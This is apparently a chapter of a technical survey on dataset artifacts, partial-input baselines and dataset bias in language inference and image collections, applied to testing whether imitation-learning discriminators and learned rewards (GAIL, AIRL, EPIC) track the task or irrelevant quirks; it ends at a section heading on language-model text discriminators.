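In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For SNLI, a standard dataset, crowd workers read image captions and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption. Without the caption, a classifier should not be able to tell the three kinds apart.

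A partial-input baseline is a classifier that never receives information the task requires. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It was right 67.0 per cent of the time on SNLI, where always giving the most common label would be right 34.3 per cent of the time. On MultiNLI, which has more varied text, it was right 53.9 and 52.3 per cent of the time on the two test sets, compared with about 35 per cent for always giving the most common label.

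It worked because the crowd workers took shortcuts. To contradict a caption, they often negated it or wrote that somebody was sleeping. For a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick", and for an entailed one, they replaced "dog" with "animal". The example in their instructions contained some of these shortcuts.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, repeated the test on ten datasets with a different classifier. It was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six of them, reaching 69.0 per cent on SNLI, and no more accurate on the other four. On one dataset it also beat the best published system that read both sentences, by 86.6 per cent to 80.6.

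Machine-written data did not remove the problem. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave the crowd workers' instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7b. A classifier that read only the hypotheses scored between 86 and 96 per cent on the models' versions and 72 per cent on the human-written ones. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions. These models are now old, but imitation learning could have the same problem, because the expert is often another model and may have more regular habits than a group of people.

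For a discriminator, the equivalent test is to train a new classifier on the same expert and learner episodes, but give it only inputs that contain nothing about the task. There are at least three candidates for a robot that lifts blocks:

- the first frames of each episode, before the arm moves
- the background, with the arm and the objects masked out
- the size of each motor command, without its direction or any image

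The score should be balanced accuracy, the average of the share of expert samples with D of at least ½ and the share of learner samples with D below ½. Żołna and colleagues also use this measure for their early frames. Chance is then 50 per cent however many samples each source supplies. Each episode has to go entirely into either the training or the test data, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A score well above 50 per cent on unseen episodes means that the data contain a difference the discriminator could use. A difference in action sizes still has to be interpreted, because an expert might move slowly out of skill, as when the block is slippery, or because of a quirk such as a stiff joystick.

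*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) applies the idea to behaviour instead of sentences. It examines benchmarks for identifying which step caused an AI agent's run to fail. On τ-bench, replaying the run could verify a decisive step in only 11.1 per cent of failures. Where such steps are rare, the labelled step is usually the one at which the agent gave up, so a rule that always picks the last step is almost always right. When the paper scored only the failures with a verified step, the best possible result from position alone fell to near random. A discriminator could use the same cue, since an expert who finishes quickly leaves few late frames. A classifier given only the time step would detect that.

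### A cue that exists may go unused, and a hidden one may remain

A successful partial-input baseline shows that a cue exists, but a model with the full input may not use it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes this distinction in its study of automated judges of agent failures. In language inference, evidence suggests that the models did use the cues. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models, all with access to both sentences, scored 93.4 per cent on the easy examples and 72.7 per cent on the hard ones.

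In *HypoNLI* (2020), Liu, Zheng and colleagues instead selected examples by phrases that hint at a label. RoBERTa, a stronger model, scored 98.9 per cent where the phrases suggested the right label and 75.8 per cent where they suggested a wrong one. The second group may also be harder for other reasons. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) checks more directly, using altered examples to test whether a full-input model is ignoring the premise.

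The opposite result, in which a classifier given only part of the input fails, is even easier to misread. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built datasets that pass this test but can still be solved with a trivial shortcut. In one, they copied every hypothesis three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only classifier can only guess, while a classifier with both sentences gets everything right. A premise-only classifier would catch this, so in a second dataset they put one code word in each sentence, and only the two words together revealed the label. For example, the word A in the premise meant entailment if the hypothesis contained B, contradiction if it contained F and neutral if it contained D.

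Feng and colleagues also found such patterns in the real SNLI. A version of the language model BERT that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1 per cent. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6 per cent, a gain equal to 15 per cent of the examples it had got wrong. For instance, adding "camera" led it to classify "The young boy is crying" correctly as a contradiction, apparently because children in captions about cameras tend to be smiling.

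Robot data could hide a quirk in the same way. Suppose a laboratory filmed the expert with camera 1 in the morning and camera 2 in the afternoon, and the learner the other way round. A classifier given only the camera or only the time of day would score 50 per cent, but one given both would score 100. Testing pairs of variables would catch this, but 20 variables make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and nobody can be sure the list of variables is complete.

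### Guessing which dataset a picture came from

In 2011, Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to identify which of 12 image datasets a picture came from, a game they called "Name That Dataset". The classifier did far better than chance. A discriminator does the same task with two datasets, one from the expert and one from the learner.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the dataset-identification test with three much larger collections of web images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A neural network trained on a million images from each identified the source of 84.7 per cent of unseen images. Chance was 33.3 per cent, and 20 machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4 per cent on the same task. A network with only about 7,000 parameters still scored 72.4 per cent, so making a discriminator small offers little protection against its learning differences of this kind.

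Liu and He ran a control that would suit imitation learning well. They drew three sets of images at random from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. With 10,000 images per set and no data augmentation, the network memorised the training images and classified all of them correctly, but it scored only about 33 per cent on new ones because the sets had no systematic differences to learn.

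The equivalent control uses only expert data. The designer splits the demonstrations at random, labels half of them as the learner's, and trains the usual discriminator to tell the halves apart. It should score about 50 per cent on unseen demonstrations, and its score on the training demonstrations measures how much it can memorise. If it can separate 100 expert episodes into two arbitrary halves perfectly, it can also separate them from the learner's episodes without using anything about the task. Żołna and colleagues test for the same fault in a discriminator already in use by comparing training and held-out demonstrations.

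The designer can also split the demonstrations by operator, recording day or camera and train the discriminator to tell the groups apart. If it scores above chance on unseen episodes, it can detect such differences, but this does not show that the learner's data differ from the expert's in the same way. With only 50 unseen episodes, each classified once, the standard error around 50 per cent accuracy is about 7 percentage points, so a score of 60 per cent would be weak evidence.

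### What separates the datasets?

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) used the same three collections to find out which differences the networks could use. They reduced every image to one kind of information at a time and trained a new classifier on each version.

| Information kept | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Average colour | 48.5 |
| All pixels, in random order | 52.2 |
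| Named boxes around objects | 61.9 |
| One-sentence caption | 63.8 |
| Type of object or surface at each pixel | 69.8 |
| Distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1 |
| Whole image | 82.0 |

A robotics team could run the same series on average colour, background, object positions and joint angles. The scores would overlap, so the team couldn't add them up or read them as shares of what the discriminator uses. But if average colour alone separated expert from learner almost perfectly, the team would know to check the lighting before training a policy.

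Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that much of the separation between these collections comes from image resolution. The collections' images had different original sizes, and shrinking them all to one size leaves traces of those differences. To test this, they generated 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp. Three networks trained on the real images each assigned between 746 and 831 of the textures to DataComp. At 640 × 640 pixels, a size more typical of CC, about half went to CC. When the researchers shrank all the real images further and then enlarged them to blur the traces, accuracy fell from about 85 per cent to about 70.

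They then grouped the images by content without using the source labels, and the groups matched the sources only 47 per cent of the time. They conclude that the real differences in content are small, which probably goes too far. Grouping follows the largest differences between images, such as dogs against cars, and can miss the fact that one collection has somewhat more dogs. Zeng and colleagues reached 63.8 per cent accuracy using only captions, which contain no pixels. The collections seem to differ in both content and resolution, and overall accuracy can't show which one a classifier is using.

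Saleknia and Sabokrou call this difficulty a "Whac-a-Mole" dilemma. A classifier trained on source labels can use any difference between the sources to tell them apart, so when researchers remove one difference, it learns to use another. A robotics team faces this problem when it matches nuisance variables, the conditions that vary without mattering to the task. The team can give both sources the same cameras, lighting, image compression and range of starting positions, then retrain the discriminator and the policy. If the policy improves, a mismatch in one of those conditions was probably harming it. Żołna and colleagues did this for the blocks' starting positions. Any difference that nobody thought to match would remain in the data.

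The meaningless textures suggest a quicker check. The team can record an idle robot in the expert's set-up and in the learner's, then run the trained discriminator on both recordings. Neither recording contains task behaviour, so a large gap in D must come from the set-ups.

### Changing one thing and leaving the rest

The tests so far mostly compare whole datasets. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed editing single examples instead. An expert on the dataset makes a small edit that usually changes the right answer. For example, a true description of two similar chow dogs facing each other in a picture becomes false when "two" is replaced with "three". The edit keeps nearly all of the original wording, including any artifacts, so a classifier that relies on those artifacts tends to give its old answer.

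Gardner and colleagues made such contrast sets for ten datasets. On DROP, which tests reading and arithmetic, a leading model's score fell from 79.9 on the original questions to 54.2 on the edited ones. It answered every question correctly in only 39.0 per cent of the sets. On film reviews the fall was smaller, from 93.8 to 84.2. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, and their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the edits had not made the questions much harder. Most edits took one to three minutes. The method can find faults but can't show that a model has none, because a model that passes may still fail on an edit that nobody made.

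*Auditing Failure Attribution* takes a record of an agent's run and moves one suspicious cue while leaving the actual error in place. Any change in the judge's answer must then come from the cue.

A discriminator test needs two kinds of edit, one that changes progress on the task and one that changes only an irrelevant detail. In a simulator, a researcher can take a frame in which the expert holds the block in the air, put the block back on the table and render the scene again. The reward should fall. The researcher then restores the block and changes only the gripper's colour, and the reward should hardly move. Logits are better for these comparisons than the discriminator's output D, because D barely changes near 0 and 1. From D = 0.99 to D = 0.999, the logit rises by 2.3.

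In the earlier success-and-brightness example, with the learner succeeding 85 per cent of the time, these edits would show that a perfect discriminator responds much more to brightness than to success. Changing failure to success would raise its logit by 0.46, while changing dark to bright would raise it by 2.94.

Edits can mislead when they produce inputs that never occur. If an edit puts the block back on the table but leaves the gripper closed in mid-air, the frame may resemble nothing in the training data, and the discriminator's output could be arbitrary. Researchers have tested trained discriminators by varying one input variable at a time, and in language models they have corrupted the expert's traces to see whether the score falls.

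### Removing the examples that are too easy

Adversarial filtering uses weak classifiers to choose the examples for a dataset. For SWAG, a 2018 multiple-choice dataset, Zellers and colleagues chose wrong answers that fooled partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT then solved the dataset easily with the full input, as Feng and colleagues point out, so the filter had made the questions hard only for the classifiers it used.

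*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a cheaper version called AFLite, which works on existing examples and doesn't retrain a large model in every round. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) gives a simple recipe for it:

1. Convert each example into a list of numbers with a language model whose training has stopped.
2. Train a logistic regression, a very simple classifier, on a random subset and use it to predict the labels of the rest.
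3. Repeat this 20 times with different subsets.
4. Remove every example that the classifiers got right in more than 80 per cent of their attempts.

Adversarial filtering is appealing because nobody has to specify the artifact first. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that AFLite can remove examples with previously unknown biases.

But filtering can discard a lot of useful data. Liu and colleagues removed SNLI training examples that contained give-away phrases, using several thresholds, and compared the results with removing the same number at random. Their strictest threshold kept 4 per cent of the data. One model trained on that data scored 53.8 per cent on the hard examples, compared with 48.9 per cent after random removal and 68.2 per cent with all the data. A milder threshold, which kept 67 per cent of the data, raised the model's score on the hard examples from 68.2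 to 70.9 per cent but lowered its overall score from 87.6 to 86.2 per cent.

Filtering can also create artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues note that deleting every contradiction containing "no" makes the word a sign that an example is not a contradiction.

AFLite would probably remove the frames that show the task if it were applied directly to a discriminator's data. Early in training, the easiest frames to classify are those in which the expert has the block in the air, because the learner can't lift it yet. A safer version would give the simple classifiers only first frames or backgrounds, remove the episodes they classify correctly, and retrain the discriminator and the policy. The resulting policy would be compared with one trained after removing the same number of episodes at random. Even this version fails if the gripper's colour differs between expert and learner in every frame,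 because a filter given the colour would remove every episode.

### The tests for a block-lifting robot

| Test | Procedure | Result that signals a quirk | What it cannot show | Run on an imitation discriminator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First frames only | Train a new classifier on frames from before the arm moves | Well above 50 per cent on unseen episodes | Whether the full discriminator uses the difference | Partly: Żołna and colleagues computed the full discriminator's accuracy on early frames |
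| Background only | Mask the arm and objects, then train a new classifier | Well above 50 per cent on unseen episodes | Quirks in the arm's appearance or movement | Proposal |
| Action sizes only | Keep the size of each command and nothing else | Well above 50 per cent on unseen episodes | Whether the difference reflects skill | Proposal |
| Expert against expert | Separate two random halves of the demonstrations | Near-perfect on training episodes, chance on unseen ones | Quirks that all demonstrations share | Proposal, though held-out demonstrations are a close relative |
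| Matched nuisance variables | Equalise the conditions in both sources and retrain | The policy improves | Effects of conditions left unmatched | Yes, for starting positions |
| Edit to the task | Put the lifted block back on the table | The logit hardly falls | Whether other parts of the task count | Yes, with corrupted traces in language models |
| Edit to a quirk | Change only the gripper's colour | The logit changes a lot | Quirks that nobody edits | Yes, as sweeps of one variable |
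| Filtering | Remove episodes that task-free inputs give away, then retrain | The policy improves more than after random removal | Quirks present in every sample | Proposal |

The first four tests need only recorded episodes and some classifier training. Edits need a simulator or a second round of filming. Matching and filtering take the most work because they require training a new policy, but they are the only tests in the table that measure whether the quirk hurts the learner.

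### A discriminator that uses a quirk has made no mistake

The comparison with language inference has a serious weakness. In language inference, the label should follow from the meaning of the two sentences, so a classifier that answers "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains "sleeping" will be wrong when the caption describes a sleeping child.

A discriminator's label records whether a frame came from the expert or the learner. If the expert's gripper is a different colour, colour is good evidence of the source, and the discriminator will be right about every new frame from the same two sources. Using colour lowers its cross-entropy loss, which is its only training objective. The designer makes the mistake later, by treating the output as a measure of how well the learner performs the task.

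Saleknia and Sabokrou describe an image as a pair, its meaningful content and its nuisance component, and note that the best possible source classifier uses both. The same division applies to an ideal discriminator. Write u for the task-relevant part of a sample and v for everything else. The logit is then

log [p_E(u) / p_L(u)] + log [p_E(v | u) / p_L(v | u)]

The first term compares how often the expert and learner produce the task-relevant part. The second compares how often they produce the remaining details when that part is the same. A designer wants only the first term as the reward, but the logit contains both.

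Accuracy is harder to interpret for a discriminator than for a language inference model, which has failed if its accuracy is at chance. A discriminator at chance may be too weak, or the learner may have matched the expert. Accuracy near 100 per cent is just as ambiguous, since the learner may not be able to do the task yet.

Finding a quirk also doesn't prove that it does harm. Under the logit reward, for example, a difference in lighting may not change which policy is best. This is why retraining the policy is worth the effort.

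A test result from one point in training can also go out of date because the learner's half of the data keeps changing. In the success-and-brightness example, an edit from failure to success has a much larger effect on the logit early in training than later, so testing only the early discriminator would give a much more reassuring result.

### Is every simple correlation spurious?

All of these tests assume that somebody can tell a quirk from a task-relevant feature. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) offer a rule for language that avoids judging each feature separately. They argue that no single word should predict the label in a language-understanding task, so any correlation between one word and the label is spurious. A word's contribution depends on its context, and even "amazing" can appear in a negative review.

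They model a biased data collector who discards some of the examples in which a word appears with the "wrong" label. If two labels are equally common and the collector discards such examples with probability r, the word appears with the favoured label in a fraction 1/(2 − r) of the remaining cases, or 52.6 per cent when r = 0.1. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this fraction and only makes the bias easier to detect. A bias of this size would typically be significant in a one-sided test at the 1 per cent level only after about 2,000 occurrences of the word.

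Their test corrects for the number of words examined, 28,000 in SNLI. A robotics team would need a similar correction. If a 1 per cent error rate is divided among the thousand irrelevant yes-or-no details in the earlier example, a detail has to be identical in 18 demonstrations before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so ten demonstrations are too few.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that correlation alone can't identify the harmful features. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein also shows that a word can matter without predicting anything by itself. If negation, favourable adjectives and unfavourable adjectives are each as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, none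 of them predicts the label alone, but adding "not" still reverses a phrase's meaning.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) raises a different problem for the rule. A model that can exploit single words can also exploit some combinations of words, so those combinations should count as spurious too. This has no clear stopping point, because the meaning of a sentence also depends on how its words combine.

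The rule works even less well for robots than for language. In a lifting task, while the learner is still bad at lifting, the block's height by itself predicts whether data came from the expert or the learner, and height is exactly what the reward should contain. A purely statistical screen would flag it along with the gripper's colour. The screen could also miss gripper closing if the expert and learner close the gripper equally often but only the expert closes it around the block.

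Eisenstein's criterion works better here. We change the feature, hold everything else fixed, and check whether the task goes any better or worse. This requires knowledge of the task, and the answer can differ between two jobs for the same robot arm. For example, grip force may be a quirk when the arm handles a wooden block, but not when it handles an egg.

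## What have researchers found by inspecting learned rewards?

The most direct way to inspect a trained discriminator is to change one input and record how the output responds. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, did this for a robotic version of Klask, a tabletop game in which each player moves a magnetic peg to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. The state is 12 numbers giving the positions and velocities of the ball and both pegs, and the action is a two-dimensional velocity command. After training a GAIL learner in simulation for about five million steps, they took validation samples from the expert and varied only the distance between peg and ball.

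### Sweeping the distance to the ball

The discriminator's logit fell steadily as the player's distance from the ball grew, with a rank correlation of −1.0. The discriminator had therefore learned a task-relevant feature, since a player has to be near the ball to hit it. The expert was a trained policy that had received a bonus for closeness to the ball during training.

But the logit ranged only from 0.00 to 0.09, so D stayed between 0.50 and 0.52. Under GAIL's usual −log(1−D), moving from far away to right beside the ball would raise the reward from 0.69 to 0.74. The learner played poorly, mostly drifting towards the centre. It still scored about 1.36 goals for each one it conceded against a cloned policy, but Sohm and colleagues tested only one trained policy of each kind.

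A rank correlation of −1.0 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it shows only that the curve never rose, which can happen even when a function barely depends on distance. Sweeping the other variables, or the same distance in an untrained network, would have provided a baseline for the 0.09.

### Was the discriminator using action size?

Sohm and colleagues note that the discriminator may have separated expert from learner by action size alone. The expert's commands stay within ±0.2 m/s, while the learner's are exactly ±1.0 m/s on 99.65 per cent of steps. Because of this confound, the researchers present the sweep as a sensitivity analysis, not as an explanation of the poor play.

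The reported accuracy counts against heavy reliance on action size. A rule that assigns every command above 0.2 m/s to the learner would be right about all the expert's samples and at least 99.65 per cent of the learner's. The discriminator was right only 55 to 60 per cent of the time, and its loss was about 0.68, compared with 0.69 for a discriminator that always outputs 0.5. The learner could also have copied the expert's slower commands, and a discriminator that relied on action size would have rewarded it for doing so. (It may have been stuck, though. Once nearly every command hits the limit, small changes to the policy no longer change how the peg moves.)

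The training procedure complicates this reading because Sohm and colleagues froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the learner's samples exceeded 75 per cent, which would stop it from fully exploiting an easy cue. A discriminator that correctly classified 75 per cent of the learner's samples and 40 per cent of the expert's would have an overall accuracy of 57.5 per cent, within the reported range. The 99.65 per cent figure may also describe only the finished policy, and commands may have been smaller earlier in training.

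Sohm and colleagues could have tested whether the cue was available by training a classifier on the velocity commands alone, using samples saved during training. A score close to 100 per cent would have meant that the cue was available all along and the discriminator failed to use it, perhaps because of the freezing rule. If the classifier had scored only 55 to 60 per cent, action sizes had not yet diverged much. Like any partial-input baseline, the classifier could show only that the cue existed. Varying the action size over a range would have shown whether the discriminator responded to it, and by how much more than 0.09. To find out whether the cue caused the poor play, they would have had to limit the learner to ±0.2 m/s and train again.

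Accuracy alone doesn't predict whether a discriminator will be useful. Zhu and Wang first tried a near-perfect discriminator on their plate-loading robot, and it didn't help. Neither did a more weakly trained one whose accuracy stayed between 0.7 and 0.8.

Knowing a discriminator's inputs can also suggest the wrong explanation. Zhu and Wang's later discriminator had no information about the object's position, and in one episode the robot put the object on the plate, then picked it up and took it away. At that stage of training, the share of episodes that succeeded at some point was 22.3 percentage points higher than the share that ended in success. The missing object position is not needed to explain this gap, because a policy trained on the expert's own action probabilities, without a discriminator, had a gap of 22.2 points.

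### Saliency maps of rewards

A sweep requires the researcher to choose a variable in advance, whereas a saliency map highlights the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, made saliency maps for learned rewards by calculating how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the reward, or by blurring one region of the image at a time and recording the effect.

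They trained each network by regression to predict the true reward on an expert's transitions, and none of their rewards came from a discriminator. Their results therefore show what can go wrong even when a network is trained on the correct rewards, which is easier than learning them as a discriminator must.

In one task, an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. The reward network received pictures from before and after each move. Computing the true reward requires the first picture, because the agent covers the goal when it arrives, but the saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible, and they tested this with hand-edited pictures. The network output nearly 1 when the goal was deleted, nearly 0 when there were two goals and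 the agent was on one of them, and a negative number when there were many goals.

Even so, a policy trained on this reward in a world with two goals did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The network assigned a reward of about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best option. The flaw would matter in a world with an object that deletes all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

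The same thing happened in the Atari game Seaquest, where the reward network relied most on the score display. In Breakout it relied on the ball, because the displayed score updates one step too late to predict the reward. Removing the score display made the Seaquest reward much noisier, but a policy trained on that noisy reward still scored 540, which was 58 per cent of the score of a policy trained on the true reward without the display. With the display present, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 41 per cent as much as the one trained on the true reward.

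Saliency maps can therefore suggest what a reward depends on, and edited inputs can test that guess, but neither predicts what a policy will do. Multiplying every reward by ten changes all the outputs but not the best policy, whereas a tiny change that swaps the ranking of the best and second-best states can send the agent somewhere else. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods flag many differences that don't affect behaviour.

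### Small tasks with one difficulty each

*DERAIL* examines rewards indirectly, using tasks so simple that a policy's failure indicates what its reward got wrong. In NoisyObs, an agent starts in a corner of a 5 × 5 grid and earns reward for staying in the centre. It observes its two coordinates and 20 random numbers. Behavioural cloning came close to the best possible score, and *DERAIL* concludes that cloning can cope with noise better than the other methods, which include GAIL and AIRL. One of the three GAIL implementations scored far below the other two. It also lagged behind them on three tasks without added noise, so its low score doesn't show that the random numbers misled its discriminator.

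The random numbers are irrelevant inputs but not quirks, because they come from the same distribution for expert and learner. A perfect discriminator would therefore ignore them, and a real one could use them only by memorising demonstrations, which is unlikely with half a million expert steps. Raising the average of one random number only in the expert's data would make NoisyObs a direct test of whether the discriminator learns a quirk.

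InitShift tests what happens when the learner starts somewhere the expert never went. The expert goes right twice through a branching path and reaches the best of four endpoints. The learner starts on the left branch, where going left earns 1 and going right loses 1. GAIL and the version of AIRL whose reward depends on actions did worse than random. The expert's data contain only moves to the right, so the learned rewards favoured that action everywhere, not just where it was correct for the expert. AIRL with a state-only reward scored close to random, which isn't a failure of AIRL because no method could have learned the better endpoint from these demonstrations.

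*DERAIL* measures policies, averaged over 15 training runs, and doesn't examine the learned rewards. In a task with two actions, a below-random score has few explanations other than a faulty learned reward. In larger tasks, the score also depends heavily on the implementation. On a task that requires following a curve, one implementation of AIRL came close to the expert while another did worse than random.

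### Distance from the true reward

When the true reward is known, researchers can compare the learned reward with it. A plain correlation would penalise harmless reward shaping, so *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the EPIC distance, which removes shaping before comparing the rewards. Computing EPIC takes three steps.

1. Convert each reward R to a standard form: R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random and independently. Any shaping term in R cancels out.
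2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions.
3. Convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

They applied this to the maze from the original AIRL experiments, using transitions from a random policy, from an expert and from a mixture of the two. They also froze each reward and trained new policies on it, in the original maze and in one where the wall had moved. The table gives average scores over nine runs, where higher is better.

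| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | New policy, original maze | New policy, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on the true reward | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
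| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Converting the results back into correlations gives AIRL's state-only reward a ρ of roughly 0.35 to 0.67 with the true reward. The version that also depends on actions has a ρ between about −0.2 and −0.7, so it is closer to the opposite of the true reward than to the true reward.

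The standard form of these distances requires the reward's values for jumps between unrelated states, such as from one end of the maze to the other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward was never trained on such transitions, so its values there may be inaccurate. These inaccuracies could account for some of AIRL's distance.

A small EPIC distance also limits the return lost by optimising reward B in place of reward A. In a finite environment, that loss is at most 16K‖A‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance, ‖A‖ is the typical size of A's values, and K is larger when the chosen transitions cover the optimal policies' behaviour poorly. But under the same coverage condition, the loss is at most 2K‖A‖/(1 − γ) whatever the distance, so the bound is informative only when D is below 0.125. In the table, it could be informative for the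 rewards learned by regression and from comparisons, but not for AIRL's. A large distance doesn't prove that a reward will train a bad policy, so that has to be tested.

### Training a new learner on a frozen reward

A test that did not rely on impossible transitions, training new policies on AIRL's rewards, also confirmed that the rewards were poor. The learners that had trained alongside those rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the same rewards after freezing scored −27.3 and −30.7 in the same maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions that the original learner took, but not on those of a policy starting from scratch. Fu, Luo and Levine had tried to reduce this problem by also training the discriminator on samples from earlier rounds.

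The algorithm that trained the new policies did well with the regression reward, so it doesn't explain the poor result with the AIRL reward. An unlucky AIRL run doesn't explain it either, because Gleave and colleagues picked the best of five. But other AIRL set-ups have done better. The original state-only reward, which transferred well to the altered maze, was linear, while Gleave and colleagues used a neural network with two hidden layers. They also trained the new policies with PPO, whereas Zhang, Liu and colleagues got good transfer with SAC.

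Retraining can also miss errors in a learned reward. Suppose the true reward ranks three places A, B, C and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. A new policy will go to A and get a perfect score, and the error will appear only if someone blocks the way to A. Gleave and colleagues built the Mirage reward to show that EPIC has a similar weakness. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random and expert transitions rarely reach that spot, so EPIC computes a tiny distance between the two rewards on either set, although policies trained on Mirage fail. Only the mixture reveals the problem. The test could miss a quirk in the same way if the quirk never varies in the transitions used.

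Recent work still uses retraining. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains policies on recovered rewards in three mazes and a simulated kitchen. Its own method, which has no discriminator, performs best or nearly best in most settings. The paper plots the adversarial methods as curves over training but its own method as a single final score, so the comparison is weaker evidence about frozen discriminators than the maze experiment.

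### Correlation with the true reward

Chen and colleagues also compared learned and true rewards on the same state-action samples in six control tasks. AIRL's rewards had an average linear correlation of 0.66 with the true rewards and an average rank correlation of 0.74. Its lowest correlations were in the kitchen task, at 0.44 and 0.63. Two GAIL-style methods whose discriminators use diffusion models did about as well as AIRL on average, at 0.63 and 0.71 for one and 0.68 and 0.76 for the other. Chen and colleagues' new method averaged 0.77 and 0.85. Discriminator rewards therefore contain considerable information about these tasks, but the correlations aren't enough to determine what accounts for the rest of the reward. Some of it may be harmless shaping, which this comparison doesn't remove.

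The success-and-brightness example shows how hard these correlations are to interpret. When the learner succeeds half the time, a perfect discriminator's logit has a correlation of 0.60 with success over the learner's samples, even though brightness already has more weight than success. A fairly high correlation therefore doesn't rule out a strong quirk. When the learner succeeds 85 per cent of the time, the correlation is only 0.11. But if the learner can't control the lighting, the logit still ranks policies correctly in both cases, so a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the quirk does harm.

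The result of an inspection also depends on when researchers do it. In *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the reward from a multi-agent version of GAIL was highly correlated with the true reward at first, but the correlation fell sharply as training continued. The reward from the corresponding version of AIRL stayed highly correlated throughout. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) isolates the discriminator's contribution to such changes by pausing the learner while continuing to train the discriminator. The reward for the unchanged policy still varied widely, so one inspection may not describe the reward that the learner received a few updates earlier.

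Episode length can inflate correlations between learned and true rewards when they are computed over whole episodes. *IQ-Learn* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.90 between GAIL's total reward per episode and the true total on Hopper. Longer episodes earn more there, so any reward that is positive at every step will tend to produce totals that rise and fall with the true ones. The correlation for a constant positive reward would show how much of the 0.90 comes from episode length.

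*Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2022) found lower figures for AIRL, 0.50 for landing a spacecraft and 0.28 for a two-legged walker, over 10,000 episodes from many different policies. It attributes this to the mix of strategies in the demonstrations, because AIRL did not separate the demonstrators' preferred strategies from their shared goal. The paper's own method, which does separate them, reached 0.61 and 0.58.

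### When nobody knows the true reward

When the demonstrators are human, there is usually no true reward to compare the learned one against. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, fitted AIRL to people crossing a simulated road and overtaking on a simulated highway. Rewards from separate training runs were fairly consistent, with correlations of about 0.85 on the first task and 0.83 on the second. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a reward is more likely to be correct if several methods produce similar rewards. But such agreement is weak protection against quirks, because all the runs and methods learn from the same demonstrations and can pick up the same irrelevant habit.

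Kim and colleagues also compared the road-crossing rewards with behaviour, across ten combinations of position on the road and distance to the nearest car. The reward was higher for stepping forward than for waiting in all ten, yet the participants waited more often than they stepped forward in six, and a learner trained with the researchers' variant of AIRL did so in four. This mismatch isn't necessarily an error in the reward, because a policy's choice of action also depends on what happens next, and stepping forward may lead to a collision.

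## Do discriminators of language-model text judge quality or style?

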